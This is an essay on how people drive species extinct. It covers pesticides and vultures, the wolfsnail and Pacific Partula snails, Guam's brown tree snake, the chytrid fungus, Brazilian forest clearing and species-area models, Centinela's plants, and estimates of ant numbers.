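A farmer who sprays an orchard wants to kill the insects, but any birds he poisons die as a side effect. He might even gain if the birds survived, since many of them eat the same insects.

Insecticides can also harm birds indirectly, by killing the insects they eat. Farmers have used one group, neonicotinoids, since the 1990s, often as a seed coating. Thomas Perrot and colleagues studied bird counts from more than 1,900 French sites in *Weak recovery of insectivorous bird populations after ban of neonicotinoids in France* (2025). Before the 2018 ban, insect-eating birds were about 12% scarcer at sites where farmers used these chemicals than where they did not. In the four years after the ban, their numbers at the treated sites rose by only 2 or 3%. Heavily treated farmland may also have fewer hedges and more of other pesticides, so neonicotinoids may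 not explain the whole difference. Neonicotinoids can persist in soil for years, which might explain the slow recovery.

People sometimes poison birds on purpose. Circling vultures can lead rangers to a dead elephant, so African poachers lace carcasses with pesticide to kill the birds. In June 2019, 537 vultures died at poisoned elephant carcasses in Botswana. Indian vultures that ate treated cows died in much the same way, but the farmers had only wanted to cure the cows.

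### When the harm became known

| Chemical | Wide use began | Harm to birds established | Main bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDT | 1945 | 1967, for eggshells | 1972 in the US, 1980s in Britain |
| Diclofenac for livestock | 1994 | 2004 | 2006 in India, Nepal and Pakistan |
| Neonicotinoids | 1990s | 2014, when Dutch researchers linked them to bird declines | 2018 in the EU, for outdoor use of the three main kinds |

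These dates roughly separate unforeseen side effects from foreseen ones. Before 2004, a farmer who treated a cow with diclofenac could not have known that it would kill vultures, so the deaths are no evidence that he was indifferent to vultures. What people did after they knew is better evidence. South Asian governments acted quickly, within two years, but an available substitute made that easier.

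The case of DDT reflects less well on people. Dead robins had appeared on sprayed American lawns in the 1950s, and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made the danger to birds famous in 1962, ten years before the ban. A 2001 treaty still allows governments to use DDT against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. They know it is harmful and accept some risk to save people, which is different from giving wildlife no weight. The European ban on neonicotinoids was mainly meant to protect bees, so any benefit to birds was largely a side effect.

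Knowledge of the danger also spreads unevenly. A pharmacist in Rajasthan who sells diclofenac for cattle today may know exactly why the sale is illegal, while the customer may never have heard that the drug kills vultures.

Some harm is unforeseen only because nobody has checked for it. Mallord and colleagues found that sales of flunixin, another livestock painkiller, had risen rapidly in Bangladesh. Flunixin is suspected of being toxic to vultures, but no country in their South Asian range has banned it. The researchers want regulators to require evidence that any new livestock painkiller is safe for vultures before licensing it.

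## Island snails and birds killed by introduced predators

From 1955, agricultural officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail native to Florida and Central America, on one Pacific island after another to kill a farm pest. In French Polynesia it wiped out most of the native tree snails within about a decade, while biologists who had studied them for years watched. Nobody could remove the wolfsnail after its release, unlike diclofenac, which governments could ban once they knew that it killed vultures.

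### The rosy wolfsnail

The pest was the giant African snail, which eats crops and garden plants. It reached Hawaii in 1936, and officials there began looking for predators in 1947. They went on to release 17 species of predatory snail, according to Christensen, Cowie and colleagues (2021) in *Biological Control of Pest Non-Marine Molluscs*. The wolfsnail, which tracks other snails by their slime along the ground and several metres up trees, did best. In 1955 officials released 616 wolfsnails at three places on Oahu, and within three years they had collected 12,000 there to stock other sites and islands.

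Snail specialists protested from the start, predicting that the predators would probably destroy the native land snails and fail to control the pest. According to Christensen and colleagues, the officials in charge were trained entomologists, whose field often uses insects that attack only one host. The wolfsnail, by contrast, eats almost any snail.

In 1967 somebody brought giant African snails to Tahiti to breed for food, and the snails soon spread to neighbouring islands. On Moorea, people took two wheelbarrow-loads from the walls of one house. Officials released wolfsnails on Tahiti in 1974 and in an orange plantation on Moorea on 16 March 1977.

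These islands were home to *Partula*, a group of tree snails about the size of a fingernail that feed mostly on dead plant matter and the film that grows on leaves. Nearly every species lived on only one island. Geneticists had mapped the *Partula* on Moorea valley by valley, so they could follow the extinction closely. Clarke, Murray and Johnson reported in *The Extinction of Endemic Species by a Program of Biological Control* (1984) that the wolfsnails were advancing by about 1.2 kilometres a year. Behind the front, the only *Partula* left were a few scattered snails of one species and its hybrids. When the geneticists put four *Partula* in a plastic lunch-box with one wolfsnail, it ate all four within a day.

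Clarke and colleagues used the speed of the advance to predict when each kind would disappear, with the last gone in 1986 or 1987. They saw "no hope of stopping the spread". In 1986 surveyors found *Partula* in just one valley, which the wolfsnails had not yet reached. Six months later the *Partula* there were gone too.

The same thing happened on the other islands as wolfsnails arrived. *Extinction accounts* (Gerlach, 2026) gives figures for Raiatea, which had about 3,000 wolfsnails per hectare in the early 1990s. They would have eaten at least 45,450 *Partula* per hectare in a year, or about 15 each, and a wolfsnail can eat around 50 snails of that size. At 45,450 a year, the densest *Partula* population before the invasion, 36,667 per hectare, would have lasted less than ten months.

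By Gerlach's count, at least 39 of the islands' 51 *Partula* species did not survive the wolfsnail invasion in the wild. Ten of those survived in captivity, which leaves at least 29 extinct. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, write that the wolfsnail eradicated 51 species in less than ten years, but that is the number the islands had originally.

The officials did not even get rid of the pest. Giant African snails became much scarcer on Moorea after 1978, but they also declined in valleys that the wolfsnails had not reached, and on Huahine before it had any wolfsnails, so disease is a likelier cause than the wolfsnails. In February 1988 the IUCN's General Assembly called for a ban on releasing carnivorous snails wherever there were unique native ones. Its resolution, *Introductions of Carnivorous Snails for Biological Control Purposes* (1988),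 also noted that there was no effective way to remove the wolfsnail from an island. Agricultural authorities were still taking it to new island groups in the 1990s.

The officials wanted to get rid of the giant African snail, and the native snails died as a side effect. It is hard to call this unforeseen after two decades of warnings, although the people who approved the release on Moorea may never have read them.

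### Necklaces and specimens

People had long been killing *Partula* on purpose. Islanders threaded shells taken from live adults into necklaces of about 250 and crowns of about 500. In 1937 a visiting zoologist noted that collectors on Huahine were shipping one species to Tahiti "by the tens of thousands". Among scientists, Henry Crampton collected 400,000 snails across the islands in the early twentieth century, and Bryan Clarke and James Murray took around 100,000 from Moorea in the 1960s.

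Collecting does not seem to have endangered any species, though the necklace trade may explain why *Partula* were relatively scarce on Huahine by the 1990s. Collectors probably killed a large share of the snails only in small areas, and the necklace makers took only adults, which left the young to replace them. Wolfsnails spread through whole valleys and ate snails of every age.

### Breeding the survivors

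Geneticists already kept nine species of *Partula* in laboratories, and zoos built a breeding programme from those colonies. The zoos added more in the early 1990s, as wolfsnails spread to the remaining islands. The programme did not save every species it took in. The last *Partula turgida* died of a parasitic infection at London Zoo in January 1996.

*Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia* (Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues, 2026) describes the attempts to reintroduce the snails. In 1995 conservationists released three species into a small reserve on Moorea with barriers against predators. The snails bred, but wolfsnails kept getting in because nobody could keep the barriers in good repair. Twenty years later, workers building another enclosure on Tahiti found wild *Partula* among Tahitian chestnut trees. Conservationists guessed that the bare, dry trunks deterred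 wolfsnails, and began releasing captive snails directly onto trees.

They marked each snail with a dab of paint, so any unmarked one must have been born in the wild. Most of the released snails vanished within months. But in September 2024 searchers on Moorea found four adult and 13 young *Partula tohiveana* that were unmarked. All were descended from four snails alive in captivity in 1988. Gerlach and colleagues call this the first invertebrate that people have re-established after it became extinct in the wild, though they say that 17 snails are only a first step. In 2025 zoos sent out their largest shipment so far, nearly 7,000 snails for four islands, according to ZSL's *7,000 'glow-in-the-dark' snails return to island homes* (2025).

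The decline of wolfsnails explains the success of *Partula tohiveana* better than the tall trees do, because all but one of the wild-born snails were living within a metre of the ground. Wolfsnails have become rare throughout the islands and have died out on some of them. Their main replacement as a predator is a flatworm from New Guinea, which probably arrived by accident with imported plants. It still kills some of the released snails, but dense vegetation may make them hard to find.

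### The brown tree snake on Guam

The brown tree snake, which is native to Australia, New Guinea and nearby islands, reached Guam by accident, probably in military cargo soon after the Second World War. The island's only native snake is a tiny burrower that eats ants and termites, but the brown tree snake climbs at night and eats eggs, chicks and sleeping adult birds.

Birds began disappearing from the south of the island in the 1960s, and by the mid-1980s most of the surviving forest birds were in the far north. Many people suspected pesticides or disease. In *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (1987), Julie Savidge compared old records of snakes and birds and found that the birds had declined in each district as the snakes spread into it. She also put out traps baited with live quail, and snakes attacked more of the quail where wild bird populations had collapsed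 than where they survived.

Guam lost ten of its twelve native forest birds. Most of these also lived on other islands, so far fewer species were lost worldwide. The Guam flycatcher is extinct. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived only because zoos took in some of the last birds. Conservationists have since established rails on two islands without the snake. In 2024 they released kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away, because snakes are still abundant on Guam.

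The snakes on Guam stayed numerous while they killed off the birds because they also ate rats and several kinds of lizard that people had brought to the island. Snakes that ate only birds would have starved as the birds ran out. Similarly, whalers went on killing the last blue whales because selling fin whales covered the cost of the voyage.

### Why island species are so vulnerable

*Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares land vertebrates that live only on islands with all other land vertebrates. Since 1500, 236 of the 7,569 island species have died out (3.1%), against 72 of about 24,300 others (0.3%). Introduced predators are a large part of the reason. Peh and Bird found that the Red List attributes 84 extinctions to invasive species alone, counting species that survive only in captivity, and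 that 91% of these extinctions were on islands.

Species that evolve for a long time without predators tend to lose their defences, or never acquire any. Many island birds can't fly, and many island animals breed slowly. *Partula* snails bear live young, a few dozen a year at most, which was enough to sustain their populations when they had few predators.

Breeding rate and refuge both affected which few *Partula* species survived. Gerlach gives birth rates for three species that have persisted in valleys with wolfsnails, and these produce 23 to 46 young a year in captivity. The species that disappeared produced 10 to 25. The ranges overlap, so fast breeding wasn't enough by itself. *Partula suturalis* was lost even though it has about 25 young a year, but it takes almost twice as long to mature as one of the survivors. Another species has only nine young a year but still lives on Tahiti's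 high peaks, where wolfsnails appear only occasionally and in small numbers.

Most island species have nowhere to retreat to. If rats wipe out the ground-nesting birds in one valley in France, birds from the next valley may replace them, but a small island may have no other population nearby. Zhang and colleagues found that a small range was among the best predictors of extinction risk. This could have been circular, because the Red List counts a small range as a reason to class a species as threatened, but the pattern remained when they left out the species listed on those grounds. *Diversity and Biological Invasions of Oceanic Islands* points out that invaders also endanger native species on protected land, so nature reserves don't solve the problem.

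### The chytrid fungus

Amphibians are the exception in Zhang and colleagues' figures, since those confined to islands are at no greater risk than other amphibians. One likely reason is the chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which has killed frogs across whole continents. It grows in the skin, through which a frog takes up water and salts. In a severe infection, the salts in the frog's blood fall so low that its heart stops.

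In *Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (2018), Simon O'Hanlon and colleagues compared the genomes of chytrid fungus samples from around the world. They traced the fungus to East Asia and dated its spread to the twentieth century, when people were shipping large numbers of live amphibians between continents. Dealers sold them as pets and for meat. Hospitals imported African clawed frogs for pregnancy tests, because a female lays eggs after being injected with a pregnant woman's urine.

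In *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019), the usual source for figures on the losses, Ben Scheele and colleagues concluded that the disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which were extinct or presumed extinct in the wild. Many of these frogs lived in or near streams on wet tropical mountains, where a species may be about as confined as on an island.

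The figure of 90 is a disputed estimate. Biologists did not identify the fungus until the late 1990s, after many of the frogs had gone, so the only evidence for some species is that they vanished suddenly at about the right time and place. Max Lambert and colleagues objected in 2020 that the data were too poor to show which species the disease had affected, or how many. Scheele and colleagues stood by their conclusions. The Red List's assessors are much more cautious about declaring amphibians extinct. In *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (2023), Jennifer Luedtke and colleagues counted only 37 species extinct from all causes, and another 185 that were possibly extinct. So 90 is plausible, but most of those losses are presumed rather than confirmed.

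The fungus can keep spreading even when the frogs it kills become rare, because American bullfrogs and some other species can carry it without falling ill and pass it on to them. A disease without such carriers often fades as its victims become scarce, because they seldom meet to infect each other.

### Killing that continues without people

Porpoises stop drowning in fishing nets once fishermen take the nets out of the water. An official who regretted releasing wolfsnails could not stop the killing that way, because the snails fed themselves, bred and spread without help. The timing of people's concern is therefore unusually important. A little caution in 1974 could have saved dozens of *Partula* species, but by 1984 the people who cared most about them could only carry some away.

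It also means that people's motives have little bearing on how much damage follows. Officials in Tahiti introduced a predator deliberately, while the people who loaded cargo for Guam did so by accident, but in both places the predator ate what it could catch. A wolfsnail hunts for food, regardless of whether its prey is a pest or the last *Partula* of its species.

People can sometimes stop the killing, but it takes deliberate effort. In *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (2022), Dena Spatz and colleagues counted 1,550 attempts to clear rats, cats, goats and other invasive vertebrates from islands, and 88% of them succeeded. Conservationists who scatter poisoned bait intend to kill the rats in order to protect the birds. On Guam, American officials have used helicopters to drop dead mice containing paracetamol, which is deadly to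 brown tree snakes. This reduces the number of snakes in patches of forest but has not cleared the island.

The fungus is harder to remove. Jaime Bosch and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had cleared it from several ponds on Mallorca. They had to take out the tadpoles, bathe them in an antifungal drug, drain the ponds, and disinfect the ponds and surrounding rocks before putting the animals back.

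## Forests cleared for farming and the species that lived in them

Landowners in north-eastern Brazil have cleared about seven-eighths of the region's forest, mostly to grow sugar cane, and at least two birds that lived nowhere else are extinct. Nobody seems to have hunted either bird or introduced a predator. Extinction by habitat loss is hard to prove, and these are two of the best-documented cases. For example, botanists thought farmers had wiped out dozens of plant species by clearing forest on a mountain ridge in Ecuador, but nearly all of those species have since been found elsewhere.

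### Sugar cane and the Atlantic Forest

The Atlantic Forest once covered 1.2 million square kilometres, most of it along Brazil's coast. About 12% is left, according to Lees and Pimm in *Species, extinct before we know them?* (2015). Planters began clearing its north-eastern end for sugar in the sixteenth century, but some large stretches of lowland forest lasted until the late 1970s. In 1975, after oil prices rose sharply, the Brazilian government launched a programme to replace petrol with ethanol made from sugar cane. The World Bank supported it, and planters cleared most of the forest that remained.

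Pereira, Dantas and colleagues (2014) report in *Status of the globally threatened forest birds of northeast Brazil* that the region's forest covers 12.1% of its original extent. Nearly half of the fragments are smaller than ten hectares, and very few are larger than 1,000.

One of the largest is at Murici, in the hills of Alagoas state. Even there, loggers, cane planters and ranchers reduced the forest from 70 square kilometres in the 1970s to 30 in 1999, according to BirdLife International's *Cryptic Treehunter Cichlocolaptes mazarbarnetti*. The Alagoas foliage-gleaner, a brown bird slightly smaller than a starling, pulled apart clusters of dead leaves to find insects. Ornithologists first collected it at Murici in 1979 and later found it in only one other forest, Frei Caneca, about 50 kilometres away.

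The cryptic treehunter lived in the same two forests and looked so much like the foliage-gleaner that for years nobody realised it was a separate species. Juan Mazar Barnett, an Argentinian ornithologist, noticed that some of the supposed foliage-gleaners sounded different. He then checked the six foliage-gleaner specimens in Brazil's National Museum and found that two, both collected in 1986, were treehunters. His description came out in 2014, after his death and seven years after the bird was last recorded.

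| Bird | Named | Last record in the wild | Red List status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alagoas curassow | 1766 | mid-1980s | extinct in the wild |
| Pernambuco pygmy-owl | 2002 | 1990 (recording), 2001 (unconfirmed sighting) | critically endangered, possibly extinct |
| Cryptic treehunter | 2014 | April 2007 | extinct |
| Alagoas foliage-gleaner | 1983 | September 2011 (video) | extinct |

Stuart Butchart and colleagues recommended in 2018 that the IUCN list the treehunter and the foliage-gleaner as extinct. They estimated a 1.8% chance that the treehunter was still alive based on past records and searches, and an 8.3% chance based on the threats it had faced. The IUCN accepted both recommendations and declared the foliage-gleaner extinct in 2019.

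The foliage-gleaner may once have lived in more places. It used to lead flocks of several species through the forest, and when Pereira and colleagues played recordings of its calls in other fragments, birds that follow such flocks came to investigate. The researchers took this as a sign that foliage-gleaners had once lived there too. The test is ingenious but not strong, because the followers might respond to any call that sounds like a flock leader's.

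The deaths of these birds were a side effect of growing cane. Planters would have lost nothing if foliage-gleaners had thrived among the cane, and the officials who designed the ethanol programme could not have considered a bird that nobody discovered until four years later. But the officials knew they were encouraging planters to clear forest full of wildlife, so they could have foreseen that animals would die, though not which species.

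### How clearing kills

Most adult birds can fly away from a falling tree, but the forest they fly to usually has about as many birds as it can feed, so some of the newcomers or residents will starve or fail to breed. A smaller forest supports fewer birds even if nobody harms them directly.

Clearing also separates the survivors. Many small insect-eating birds of the forest floor and understorey will not cross a wide field of cane, so a fragment that loses its last pair of a species may never get another. Separation can harm even strong fliers. The purple-winged ground dove fed on the seeds of bamboos that fruit all at once over hundreds of square kilometres and then die, so it had to keep finding new patches. Lees and Pimm think it died out because too little forest was left for it to live that way, and they compare it to the passenger pigeon.

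Small populations can die out by chance. Suppose a forest fragment has room for only a few pairs of birds, and five young survive to replace their parents. There is a one in 16 chance that all five are the same sex, in which case they are the last generation. If the species lives in 16 such fragments, it will lose about one population per generation in this way alone. In unbroken forest, a bird without a mate could look for one in the next valley. Inbreeding and Allee effects add to the danger, and Sodhi, Brook and Bradshaw explain in *Causes and Consequences of Species Extinctions* that together these problems can wipe out a small population after the original threat has gone.

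The fragments also deteriorate, because wind and sun dry out their edges and fires spread into them from the fields. The treehunter looked for food in bromeliads, plants that grow on the branches of trees. According to BirdLife International, the bromeliads declined as the forest became more open and as planters frequently burned cane waste, which raised temperatures.

Logging roads and smaller forests make animals easier for hunters to reach. Lees and Pimm write that hunters exterminated the Alagoas curassow, a large, edible ground bird, in the wild, while *The Alagoas Antwren Myrmotherula snowi is in imminent danger of extinction* attributes its loss to deforestation. Both explanations are probably right, since hunters could hardly have found every curassow while the forest was still large.

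To measure how fast forest fragments lose species, biologists in the Brazilian Amazon netted birds in a set of plots before ranchers cleared the surrounding forest, and again about 25 years later. *Understory Bird Communities in Amazonian Rainforest Fragments* reports that by then the one-hectare fragments had lost 44–84% of their bird species, the ten-hectare fragments 31–45%, and the 100-hectare fragments 8–16%. All these species survived in the surrounding region, where a good deal of forest remained or was growing back, but a species that lives only in fragments could go extinct through such losses.

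### Estimating losses from area

Ecologists often estimate how many species clearing will eliminate from the relation between area and number of species:

$$S = cA^z$$

Here $S$ is the number of species in an area $A$, $c$ is a constant that depends on the region and the kind of organism, and $z$ measures how quickly the number of species rises with area. Because $z$ is less than 1, doubling the area less than doubles the number of species. If clearing reduces a forest from $A$ to $A_1$, the share of species lost is

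$$1 - \left(\frac{A_1}{A}\right)^z$$

and $c$ cancels out. For a forest that has lost 90% of its area, with $z$ at the commonly used value of 0.25, this gives

$$1 - 0.1^{0.25} \approx 0.44$$

So 44% of the species should disappear.

| Forest cleared | Species lost if $z$ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 68% |

Clearing the first half of the forest eliminates only 16% of its species, but clearing the last tenth would eliminate the remaining 56%. The reason, according to *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss*, is that many species that occur across a large area of habitat also occur in small parts of it. The same article cites values of $z$ from 0.2 to 0.8 for birds, ants and plants. For a forest that has lost 90% of its area, those values imply a loss of 37% to 84% of its species.

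The Atlantic Forest as a whole has 215 bird species that live nowhere else. With 12% of the forest left and $z$ at 0.25, the formula predicts that 41% of them, or about 88, will go extinct. Lees and Pimm could name only seven that were probably extinct or survived only in captivity.

### Extinction debt

One explanation for the gap is that most of the extinctions have not happened yet. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for species that are still alive but bound to die out because of damage already done. The Alagoas antwren, another small bird of the north-eastern forests, may be an example. Planters had cleared most of its forest by the early 1980s, and in 2014 Pereira and colleagues thought fewer than 30 of the birds survived. The researchers expected even fragments of 10,000 hectares, larger than any in the region, to keep losing species.

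Thomas Brooks and Andrew Balmford found some support for this explanation in *Atlantic Forest Extinctions* (1996). The number of bird species the formula predicted would die out was close to the number then listed as threatened. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because assessors partly rely on habitat loss when they classify a species as threatened. It also doesn't show that the threatened birds are bound to die out, since forest can grow back and conservationists can intervene.

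### He and Hubbell's objection

In *Species-area relationships always overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* (2011), Fangliang He and Stephen Hubbell argued instead that the predictions were too high in the first place, because ecologists were using the species–area curve backwards.

Finding a species usually takes less land than destroying it. If a tree grows in five places in a forest, a botanist surveying a growing area records it at the first place she reaches, but a farmer clearing the forest doesn't exterminate it until he has cleared all five. He and Hubbell therefore concluded that a curve showing how many species are found as the surveyed area grows can't be reversed to predict how many are lost as forest is cleared. They proposed counting the species that live only inside the cleared area, which gives lower estimates of extinction.

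The difficulty with this argument is that every species either lives somewhere in the remaining forest or lived only in the part that farmers cleared, so on any actual map, counting the survivors and counting the losses must give the same answer. The two methods disagree because the older one treats the remaining forest as one compact block, while He and Hubbell's treats the cleared land as one. The blogger boboh (2011) pointed out in *Species-area relationships don’t overestimate extinction rates from habitat loss* that the two areas can't both be circles. If farmers clear a round hole in the middle of a forest, the remaining ring passes through more kinds of country than a compact block of the same size, so it probably contains more species.

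Henrique Pereira, Luís Borda-de-Água and Inês Santos Martins raised a similar objection in *Nature* in 2012, that the result depends on where the clearing takes place. In the same issue, Chris Thomas and Mark Williamson argued in *Extinction and climate change* (2012) that He and Hubbell had used biased estimates and unsuitable data. They also pointed out that species die out for reasons other than habitat loss. *He and Hubbell reply* agreed about the other causes but rejected the argument about geometry. He and Hubbell defended their position again in *Estimating extinction from species-area relationships*, after Jacob Bock Axelsen and colleagues argued that the older method was correct.

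*On the decline of biodiversity due to area loss* (Keil, Storch and Jetz, 2015) compared patterns of clearing for three groups of organisms on four continents. Losses were highest when habitat disappeared from the edge of a region inwards, lower when it disappeared from the centre outwards, and lowest when it disappeared at random. The critics were therefore right that the older method overestimates losses from some patterns of clearing, but their claim that it always does so is too strong.

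*Species–area relationships and biodiversity loss in fragmented landscapes* makes clear that both methods estimate which species lose all their habitat and leave out those that die out later because too little remains. This omission matters in north-eastern Brazil, where the forest survives as scattered pieces. These pieces probably include some habitat for more species than a single block would, which reduces the immediate losses. But many of them are too small to support those species for long, so the scattering should increase later losses.

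Some species can also live on farmland, all of which the formula counts as lost habitat. Pereira and colleagues found Forbes's blackbird along the edges of cane fields and nesting in mango trees near houses.

### The plants of Centinela

Centinela is a foggy ridge of about 40 square kilometres in the Andean foothills of western Ecuador. Its forest was untouched when botanists first sampled it in 1975, according to the Natural History Museum, but farmers had cleared almost all of it by 1988. Calaway Dodson and Alwyn Gentry, who had spent years collecting there, reported in 1991 that 90 plant species had lived only on the ridge and were probably extinct. The biologist E. O. Wilson then coined the term "Centinelan extinction", and Centinela became the standard example of how clearing one small forest could wipe out dozens of species.

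White, Pitman and colleagues (2024), in *Refuting the hypothesis of Centinelan extinction at its place of origin*, checked whether the plants had lived nowhere else. Dodson and Gentry had never published a full list of them, so White and colleagues reconstructed a list of 98 species from a typewritten 1983 checklist. They then searched for those species in plant collections, published research and nearby forests. Botanists had collected 97 of the 98 elsewhere, all except a tiny orchid.

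In November 2021 the team searched a forest on the neighbouring Andean slopes for four of the plants and found two within an hour. One was an orange-flowered herb that botanists had named *Gasteranthus extinctus* in 2000 because they thought it had died out. *Rediscovery of Gasteranthus extinctus* lists five sites for it, between 4 and 25 kilometres from where botanists first collected it.

By 1991 collectors had already found nearly all the plants elsewhere, but the specimens were in many different institutions, and Dodson and Gentry could not yet search the records together. White and colleagues found that some of the forest had also survived farming, in at least 19 fragments of 8 to 144 hectares, along with thousands of mature trees in pastures and ravines. Botanists had stayed away for 25 years because they believed there was nothing left to collect.

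The figure of 97 out of 98 leaves out another 42 plants on the old checklist that nobody has identified. White and colleagues expect those to turn up elsewhere too, but nobody can check until someone identifies them. A dried specimen also shows only that a plant grew in a place when somebody collected it, and farmers have cleared a lot of forest in western Ecuador since then.

White and colleagues classify 156 of the 886 plant species recorded at Centinela as threatened. They expect many to die out unless people protect them, because some surviving populations have only a handful of plants. Mongabay's *Extinction or just unseen* (2026) also describes a forest that has lost much of its area but kept its flora.

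The evidence for extinction is much stronger in Brazil, where many more people look for birds than look for herbs and orchids in Ecuador. By 2014, more than 20,000 photographers had contributed over a million pictures to WikiAves, a Brazilian website. Ornithologists had also searched repeatedly for the foliage-gleaner using recordings of its calls. If it still lived in the few forests that suited it, somebody would very probably have found it.

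### Why so many species are threatened and so few proven extinct

*Using the IUCN Red List to map threats to terrestrial vertebrates* (Harfoot, Johnston and colleagues, 2021) found that farming is, on average, the threat most likely to affect a land vertebrate today. But farmers seldom clear a species' whole range, because they want good land and often leave steep or stony ground until last. A bird species that has lost nine-tenths of its forest may well count as threatened, but it survives as long as the last tenth supports it.

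Whether clearing reaches the last tenth of a species' habitat depends largely on the size of its range. Americans cleared much of the forest in the eastern United States, but few bird species went extinct. All About Birds' *Will We Soon See Another Wave of Bird Extinctions in the Americas* gives Stuart Pimm and Robert Askins's explanation that most of those birds had very large ranges, so some of their habitat survived. Many South American birds have small ranges, which an expanding plantation can cover entirely.

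It takes time to prove that a species is extinct. NRDC's *What the Eight Latest Bird Extinctions Can Tell Us* reports that two South American birds feared extinct reappeared while Butchart and colleagues were working on their eight-year study. Whalers noticed when they could no longer find blue whales because they were looking for them, but a cane planter has no reason to notice that a small brown bird has disappeared. Biologists may have to search hundreds of forest fragments before they can be sure it is gone.

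Some extinctions go unrecorded. If Mazar Barnett had not compared those museum specimens, nobody would know that the cryptic treehunter had existed. Lees and Pimm describe a possible earlier case. In the seventeenth century, naturalists in north-eastern Brazil described and painted a large curassow with a yellow beak. Ornithologists have never found such a bird there. It may have been a separate species or a local population of a species that survives elsewhere.

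These extinctions happen slowly enough to give people time to prevent some of them. Breeders took in a few wild Alagoas curassows in the late 1970s, and by 2014 there were more than 100 purebred birds in captivity. Pereira and colleagues proposed buying land to connect the larger forest fragments, but thought the Alagoas antwren might die out before new trees could grow. They suggested considering captive breeding for it too. Keepers had little experience with such birds, so Pereira and colleagues advised them to practise on a more common antwren first.

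## Ants, locusts and other insects

Ants as a group are not close to extinction. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022) that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for each person. Builders and farmers destroy nests every day without making ants scarce. But ant species that live in only one small area are doing much worse. Even great numbers did not save the Rocky Mountain locust, which formed the largest swarm on record in 1875 and was extinct about thirty years later.

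### Counting ants

The first published estimate of the number of ants on Earth, one quadrillion, appeared in a 1983 children's book of animal facts, according to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022). The biologists Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson later estimated about ten times as many by assuming that 1% of the world's insects are ants. But their figure for all insects came from a biologist who had applied insect densities in south-eastern England to all the land on Earth.

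Schultheiss and colleagues instead estimated the number of ants from samples. They collected 489 studies from every continent where ants live. In the most useful ones, biologists had extracted all the ants from a measured area of fallen leaves, which gives a number per square metre. Schultheiss and colleagues averaged these numbers for each type of environment, such as rainforest or savanna, multiplied each average by that environment's total area and added up the results. This gave three quadrillion ants on the ground. They then added ants that live in trees, using 24 studies in which biologists had blown insecticide into the canopy and collected what fell.

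Both methods catch mainly ants that are out looking for food, while most of a colony stays in the nest. Schultheiss and colleagues assumed that foragers make up 22% of a colony. The ground and tree ants together came to about 4.4 quadrillion, so the total is

$$\frac{4.4}{0.22} = 20 \text{ quadrillion}$$

These ants have an average dry weight of 1.24 milligrams, half of it carbon, so together they contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon. That is more than wild birds (about 2 million tonnes) and wild mammals (about 7 million) combined, and about a fifth as much as people.

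The stated margin of error is 5 quadrillion ants, or about 3 million tonnes of carbon. At the low end of that range, ants would weigh about as much as wild birds and mammals combined. The margin reflects only how much the samples vary, and the assumed share of foragers in a colony matters more. If foragers made up 44% of a colony, the estimate would fall by half. But the estimate is more likely to be too low, since some foragers are always in the nest and Schultheiss and colleagues left out ants that live entirely underground.

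Fayle and Klimes also expect the estimate to rise. In one rainforest in Borneo, biologists who sprayed every level of the canopy collected 806 ants per square metre, while those who sprayed from the ground collected 40. But Fayle and Klimes note that the estimate could be too high in one respect, because biologists probably prefer to sample undisturbed places. People have altered 55% of the world's ice-free land, and ants may be scarcer there.

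In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023) separately estimated that there are 50 quadrillion ants, not counting those in trees, with a range of 10 to 90 quadrillion. They criticised Schultheiss and colleagues for averaging the weights of a list of ant species without accounting for how common each species is. Yet the two teams' estimates of ants' total weight are almost the same. The number of ants is uncertain by a factor of several, but it is enormous even at the low end of the range.

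### The ants of Fiji

An estimate for a single date can't show whether ants are increasing or declining, and biologists have rarely kept counting ants in one place over decades. Short counts can be misleading. *Insect Diversity in Eastern Mediterranean Maquis Exhibits Extensive Variation* describes a three-year survey that recorded 50 ant species, 19 of which appeared in only one year. Someone comparing only two of those years might have concluded that many species had vanished, although the total was similar each year.

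In *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025) used genetic evidence to estimate that 79% of the ant species found only in Fiji are in decline. The declines began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and have accelerated in the past 300. Fiji has 88 ant species found nowhere else, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026), so about 70 are declining.

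Liu and colleagues sequenced DNA from more than 4,000 ants in museum collections. Most were fairly recent, as OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of ‘insect apocalypse’* explains, but the genomes of living animals carry traces of past population sizes. Many new mutations survive in a growing population, so a large share of its genetic variants are rare. A shrinking population loses its rare variants first.

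Ant species that people had recently brought to Fiji were expanding, and native species that also live on other Pacific islands generally were too. Beckwith writes in *Revealed* that these ants do well in disturbed lowlands, while most species found only in Fiji live in intact forest high in the mountains. The species most sensitive to habitat disturbance were the most likely to be declining.

Geneticists disagreed about the passenger pigeon because natural selection can reduce genetic diversity in a way that looks like a fall in numbers. A species that has split into isolated groups on separate mountains can also look as if it has declined, and many of Fiji's own ants live in such places. The estimated dates of the declines depend on how fast the researchers assume mutations build up. But the researchers used the same method for both kinds of ant and found opposite trends, which would be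 surprising if the declines were only an error in the method.

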